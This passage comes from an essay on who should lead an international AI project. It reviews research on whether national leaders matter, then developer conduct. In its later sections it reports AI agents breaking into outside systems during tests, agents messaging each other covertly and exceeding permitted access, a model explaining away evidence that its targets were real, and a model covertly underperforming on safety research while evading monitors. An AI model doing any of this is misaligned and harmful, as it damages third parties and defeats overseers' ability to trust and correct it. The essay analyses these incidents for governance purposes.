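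CERN was right that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, and any physicist could check its argument because the evidence was public. But outsiders who disagreed had almost no way to stop the collider. An AI project would find it harder to reassure them, because much of its evidence would be secret and superintelligence has no equivalent of the billions of years of natural particle collisions that CERN could cite. It would therefore need an independent board, which CERN did without.

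Coral's *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* rejects nuclear weapons as a model for AI and prefers the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA. That project finished in 2003, ahead of schedule and under budget. Laboratories in several countries could each work on a different stretch of DNA and publish the results within a day. The project is a good precedent for sharing safety research but a poor one for frontier models, because nobody had to keep the genome secret.

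### What happens when a national leader dies

A few famous projects cannot show how much leaders matter in general. Comparing economic performance under different leaders cannot show it either, because a recession can bring down a government and a boom can keep it in office. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. They excluded assassinations and, in records of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, found 57 deaths with enough economic data before and after.

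For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth rates fluctuate anyway, so they asked whether the changes were larger than usual for that country. Their measure, *J*, divides the average squared change by the amount expected from ordinary fluctuations. If leaders make no difference, *J* should be about 1. If they do, *J* = 1 + *Tθ*²/*σ*², where *T* is the five years, *σ* is the normal variation in annual growth (about 6 percentage points), and *θ* is how much faster a country grows under a leader one standard deviation better than average. The formula assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to his predecessor's.

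*J* was 1.31, so *θ* is 6 × √(0.31/5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make an economy about 16 per cent larger. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards.

The results differed greatly depending on how freely the leader could act. The last column below gives the probability of changes this unusual if leaders did not matter. It comes from a second test, which ranks each change against others in the same country.

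| Leaders | Deaths | *J* | Effect of a better leader on annual growth | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 1.5 points | 1.7% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 2.1 points | 4.0% |
| Democratic leaders | 22 | 1.00 | None detected | 10.6% |
| Autocrats without political parties | 9 | – | – | 0.1% |
| Autocrats with political parties | 15 | – | – | 60% |

The groups are small, especially the nine autocrats without parties, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the pattern is what one would expect if institutions limit how much difference a leader can make. When Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes in the full sample, which suggests that their method does not produce effects from noise.

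Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, reached similar results with a different method. They shuffled the order of each country's leaders, keeping each leader's years in office together, and checked whether the real order fitted changes in growth better than the shuffled ones. Using data from 1876 to 2010, they also put the effect of a better leader at about 1.5 points. They found effects in autocracies and in countries that had changed their form of government, but little evidence of them in countries that were always democracies.

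They applied the same test to the chief executives of large American companies and found a clear effect on only one of nine measures, the amount of cash the company held. This modestly supports the weak claim that the head of a monopoly matters more than the head of one competing company. However, none of the nine measured safety, and a reckless company could be very profitable until it had an accident.

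Berry and Fowler also point out that democracies may choose leaders of more even quality. If that were the whole explanation, it would favour better selection over stronger limits. Monarchs help separate the effects of selection and limits, because royal families do not choose their heirs for ability. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studied 339 European rulers between about 1000 and 1800. To avoid judging rulers by the success of their kingdoms, it used inbreeding, which was common in royal families. Inbreeding tended to make heirs less able, and nobody at the time understood how much. Carlos II of Spain was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister, although his parents were uncle and niece.

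Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a ruler one standard deviation more able than average expanded his territory by about 16 per cent and its urban population by 14 per cent. Ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other institutions seriously limited the ruler's power. Rulers in both groups inherited their positions, so better selection is unlikely to explain the difference. This is the strongest evidence here that limits on power can substitute for good leaders.

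The main challenge to this research is that good leaders are hard to recognise. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. Of about 650 leaders with complete data and at least three years in office, only about 45 had an effect that could be distinguished from zero. Assuming all leaders were equally good gave smaller errors than judging them by growth during their time in office. The best estimate of a leader's effect is about a sixth of the difference between actual and expected growth. If a country grew 3 percentage points faster than expected, its leader probably deserves credit for only half a point.

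Berry and Fowler cite this work as evidence that leaders vary at least as much in democracies, but the 2020 version finds more variation in autocracies. It also finds that autocrats' effects are no easier to identify, because growth in their countries is more erratic. If economists with decades of data cannot tell which presidents were good, a committee choosing the director of an AI project should not rely much on a candidate's record of success. The committee would learn more from how the candidate had made decisions, but it should still assume that it might have chosen badly.

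Limits on leaders restrain good ones as well as bad ones. Jones and Olken note that democratic institutions might have prevented Samora Machel's disastrous economic policies in Mozambique, but might also have blocked Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China. It is unclear whether such limits help economic growth overall. The case for them looks stronger for an AI project, where a bad decision might be permanent and a good one could usually wait a few months. It would be weaker if the members needed a brave director to stop a dangerous training run, which is a reason to let junior staff halt one too.

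Economic growth is also a very different outcome from AI safety. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, though wars are rare and their sample might have missed an effect. They also found that a leader's years in office did not predict how growth would change after his death, which gives no support to Lord Acton's view that power corrupts, at least for the economy. But even the autocrats without parties needed soldiers and officials, so a director whose AI had replaced them would be less constrained than anyone in the data.

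## What today's developers and governments show about who would be in charge

If governments founded an AI project in the next few years, they would probably fill its senior posts with people from the companies that now build frontier models and from their own ministries, because almost nobody else has relevant experience. These people's recent conduct is more direct evidence about a future director than the history of monarchs and presidents. Most of this evidence is American, which makes it relevant to plans like MacAskill's that give the United States most of the votes.

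### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board legally controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive at any time, an arrangement Popper might have liked. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

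People still disagree about who was right. A law firm that investigated for the new board blamed a breakdown of trust, said the old board had not acted out of concern about safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The old directors handled the dismissal badly, explaining almost nothing to the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

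The council of an international project could meet the same resistance if it dismissed a popular director. A worldwide ban would help the council, because the staff could not threaten to do the same work for a competitor. But if AI did most of the work, the staff's loyalty would matter less than who controlled the AI, and a director who refused to give up that control might be impossible to dismiss.

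### Anthropic's promise to pause and its voting structure

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors carried on. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 cited the change as one reason to call Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

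Kaplan's reason is partly right. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would, though the benefit is still large. Anthropic also changed its policy openly, which a less honest company might not have done. But the promise was most valuable as a restraint that would hold even when keeping it became difficult, and the company removed it when competition made that difficult. Governments should therefore not rely on a promise that a project's leaders can change on their own.

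The voting rules of these companies may also matter to an international project. MacAskill's project would hire one or more existing companies, and whoever controls a contractor could influence the project's work unless the treaty prevented it. Fortune described Anthropic's voting rules in October 2026, after the company filed to sell shares to the public. A trust, whose trustees cannot directly hold company stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company of the seven founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

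The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they can do so without losing any of this control. This separates their power from their wealth, which weakens one selfish motive for hurrying. It also means they would not lose their votes by running the company badly. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. The trust is a real check, since a board it elected could dismiss the chief executive. But the company can amend the trust's powers, and OpenAI's experience shows that a legal right to dismiss someone may not be enough.

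Other companies also concentrate control. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold just over half the votes at its parent company. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Ministers could overrule or replace the leaders who joined the project from these companies, and some of those leaders have not answered to anyone in that way for many years.

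### How the companies noticed the break-ins

In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. On 12 May, AI agents that were meant to work separately began leaving each other messages. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not understand how significant this was. In early July, the agents' activity took down an internal service. Staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

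Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, more than seven weeks after its staff saw the first signs. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees told executives months before the incident that OpenAI was not watching its tests closely enough. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT appeared in late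 2022. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything, so Anthropic disclosed a failure that might otherwise have stayed secret.

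Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January, in its first search and found it in August while collecting records for METR. The company also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because a mistake had left the test machines online and Claude had said it believed the targets were simulated. In September Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing its task. It admitted that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

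*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes a slower disclosure. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but did not reach individual medical records. OpenAI learned of this in mid-August but did not tell the agency until 10 September, and then only by email to a general government inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month. OpenAI said it had wanted to give a full account, then apologised and agreed that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

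| Incident | When it happened | Company identified it | Affected party told | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Three Anthropic incidents | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | Anthropic |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | By September | Anthropic |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | Mid-August | 10 September | OpenAI |

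Outsiders found other cases. Transluce, an independent research group, discovered that OpenAI's agents had used websites of the American stock market regulator and the Commerce Department in unauthorised ways, according to Görgen (2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). The agencies said this exposed no private data (Elliott and Huo, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*). Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*) then found two failed hacking attempts by AI agents and aggressive probing of many American government sites, but no access to secret information. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes evidence that some activity may have continued into September, after OpenAI had announced new safeguards.

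The companies' response was better than their supervision. OpenAI paused part of its training, put its largest planned run on hold, and had two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate independently. In September it decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it tended to deceive users. Anthropic gave METR wide access to its records and let its employees share confidential information. These steps were expensive or embarrassing, and no law required most of them.

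According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Moving the work from a company to a government body would therefore not eliminate this kind of mistake, although the institute did report it.

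METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, published in October 2026, is more direct evidence about competence. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

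Anthropic deserves credit for letting an outside group see this material and publish such a critical judgement. But reassurance based on models' limited capabilities stops holding as models improve, and an international project would exist to build more capable ones. A board that had to approve those models would need much better evidence than any company has yet produced.

### The White House accord

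On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agreed to introduce internal controls, form a team to prevent its models from hacking other systems, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Görgen objects that no public authority would receive the audits.

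The accord has some merit. It came only ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, while Congress was at an impasse, and its text allows for some of its steps to become law later. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies had already taken or promised some of these measures. The accord also does not meet one of Madison's conditions, because the companies choose and pay the people who check them.

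In October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the group reports to the president and his chief of staff, and that its stated purpose includes keeping America in the lead. Clayton used to run the agency that regulates stock markets, which is useful experience for a system based on audits. None of the four made a career in AI research, so they would depend heavily on others for technical advice.

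The task force has since become somewhat stricter. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. The task force responded that reporting security incidents and repairing any harm was "not optional" for companies (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). In December, the companies agreed with the task force to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

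A president who wanted a careful international project would have to give up some of the American lead, and Trump has shown little interest in doing that. On the day of the accord, he said the race with China would have a winner and no "second place". The two governments had agreed the previous week on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything because America was ahead. His successors may think differently, but a project founded under this administration would probably have leaders instructed to win the race with China.

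### Nationalisation

Some people want to take AI away from the companies altogether. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and its owners untrustworthy. He attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking models does not make smaller harms legal. His stronger point is that the public cannot see inside the companies. When a senior researcher at Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger is real or the industry is exaggerating its own importance.

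Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects to outright government ownership and to the softer option of the state taking shares in AI companies or part of their profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take a half stake in each large one, and officials in the Trump administration have discussed smaller stakes. Thierer argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas under government ownership officials would have to choose which firms and methods to support. He also fears for free speech, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

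Ackerman gives good reasons to distrust the present owners but does not show that a government would do better. Nationalisation would give the president control of both the army and the best AI, the combination that critics of a single project fear most. Thierer's argument about innovation is strong for ordinary products, where a better idea can replace one that fails, but much weaker if a failure could be catastrophic or if the aim is to slow development. His warning about political control still applies, and a government that owned shares would also profit from the rapid development it was supposed to restrain.

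An international project would partly answer each objection. It would take AI away from private owners without handing it to one president, provided the other members could actually refuse that president's demands. But several governments would then have to agree on which methods to support, and that can go badly, as it did at ITER.

### Reliance on AI staff

Much of a project's staff would be AI, whoever led it. AI already does some safety work at a scale people could not match. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins, it scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out. Reviewing those at five minutes each would have taken one person about 400 years of full-time work.

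Adding copies of one AI model as reviewers protects a project much less than adding independent people, because the copies are likely to share the same flaws. If one copy overlooks a problem in a safety test, a thousand more may overlook it too. Human researchers differ in character and judgement, and a director can interview them.

AI workers may also do worse work than they could. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without saying so. On comparable coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was presented as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI accepts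 that for many of these tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

This is dangerous for an honest director because bad work can look like a real result. The director might abandon a good safety method because the AI had tested it badly, or trust a model because the AI had not looked hard for faults. It could also shift the project's balance from safety toward speed. If the same gap held across all of the project's research, equal effort on safety and capability would produce only ten units of safety work for every sixteen of capability work. Putting 1.6 times as much effort into safety would correct this, but the director would have to know about the gap.

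Using AI to watch AI does not fully solve the problem. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed its most worrying break-in, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at risk. People could repeat a sample of the AI's work, or give it the same task under different descriptions and compare the results, as OpenAI did. They could also have another developer's model check the work. That would be harder in a monopoly, where every advanced model would come from one developer and might share the same faults.

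An AI with ethical doubts could also restrain a bad director, but only by refusing openly. If it quietly did poor work instead, the board could not tell whether it was resisting a wrong instruction or undermining a good one. Competent leaders of an AI project would therefore need to be good at detecting when their staff were misleading them, and the companies have only begun to learn how to do this.

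### Conduct without rivals

Competition explains some of the worst parts of the companies' record. OpenAI's executives hurried tests to meet release dates, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because its rivals had made no such promise. The same people might be more careful in a project that had no rivals and no products to release.

Outside pressure also explains some of the developers' best conduct. Anthropic searched its records only after a competitor disclosed a break-in, and without that disclosure it might have taken much longer to find its own incidents. Independent researchers, journalists and an angry foreign government revealed facts about OpenAI that the company had missed or been slow to share. A monopoly with secrecy rules would escape most of this pressure.

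The most useful evidence is conduct that competition does not explain well. OpenAI failed to pass a warning from one team to another and failed to telephone the Australian government. Anthropic relied on what its model reported about its own beliefs. These were failures of organisation and judgement, and the same people would probably make similar ones in an international project. They might also still be willing to investigate their mistakes and publish the results, though both companies had reputations to protect when they did so.

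The record therefore supports more confidence that these developers can build AI, and explain afterwards what went wrong, than that they can notice trouble in time. It is weaker evidence about whether they are trustworthy. It includes late disclosures, ignored warnings and a dropped promise, but no known attempt to seize power, and none of these leaders has yet had a superintelligence to attempt it with. The government's record has a similar gap, because a president who regulates AI lightly while companies own it might behave differently if he controlled it himself.

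Governments could collect better evidence about candidates before choosing a director. Under Brundage's gradual merger, companies would share security work and then safety research long before they pooled their best models. Officials could watch which leaders promptly reported their own errors, accepted being overruled and listened to worried staff once rivalry gave them less excuse not to. This would test competence more fairly than the present race does, but it would still be a weak test of trustworthiness, since a dishonest candidate could behave well until appointed.
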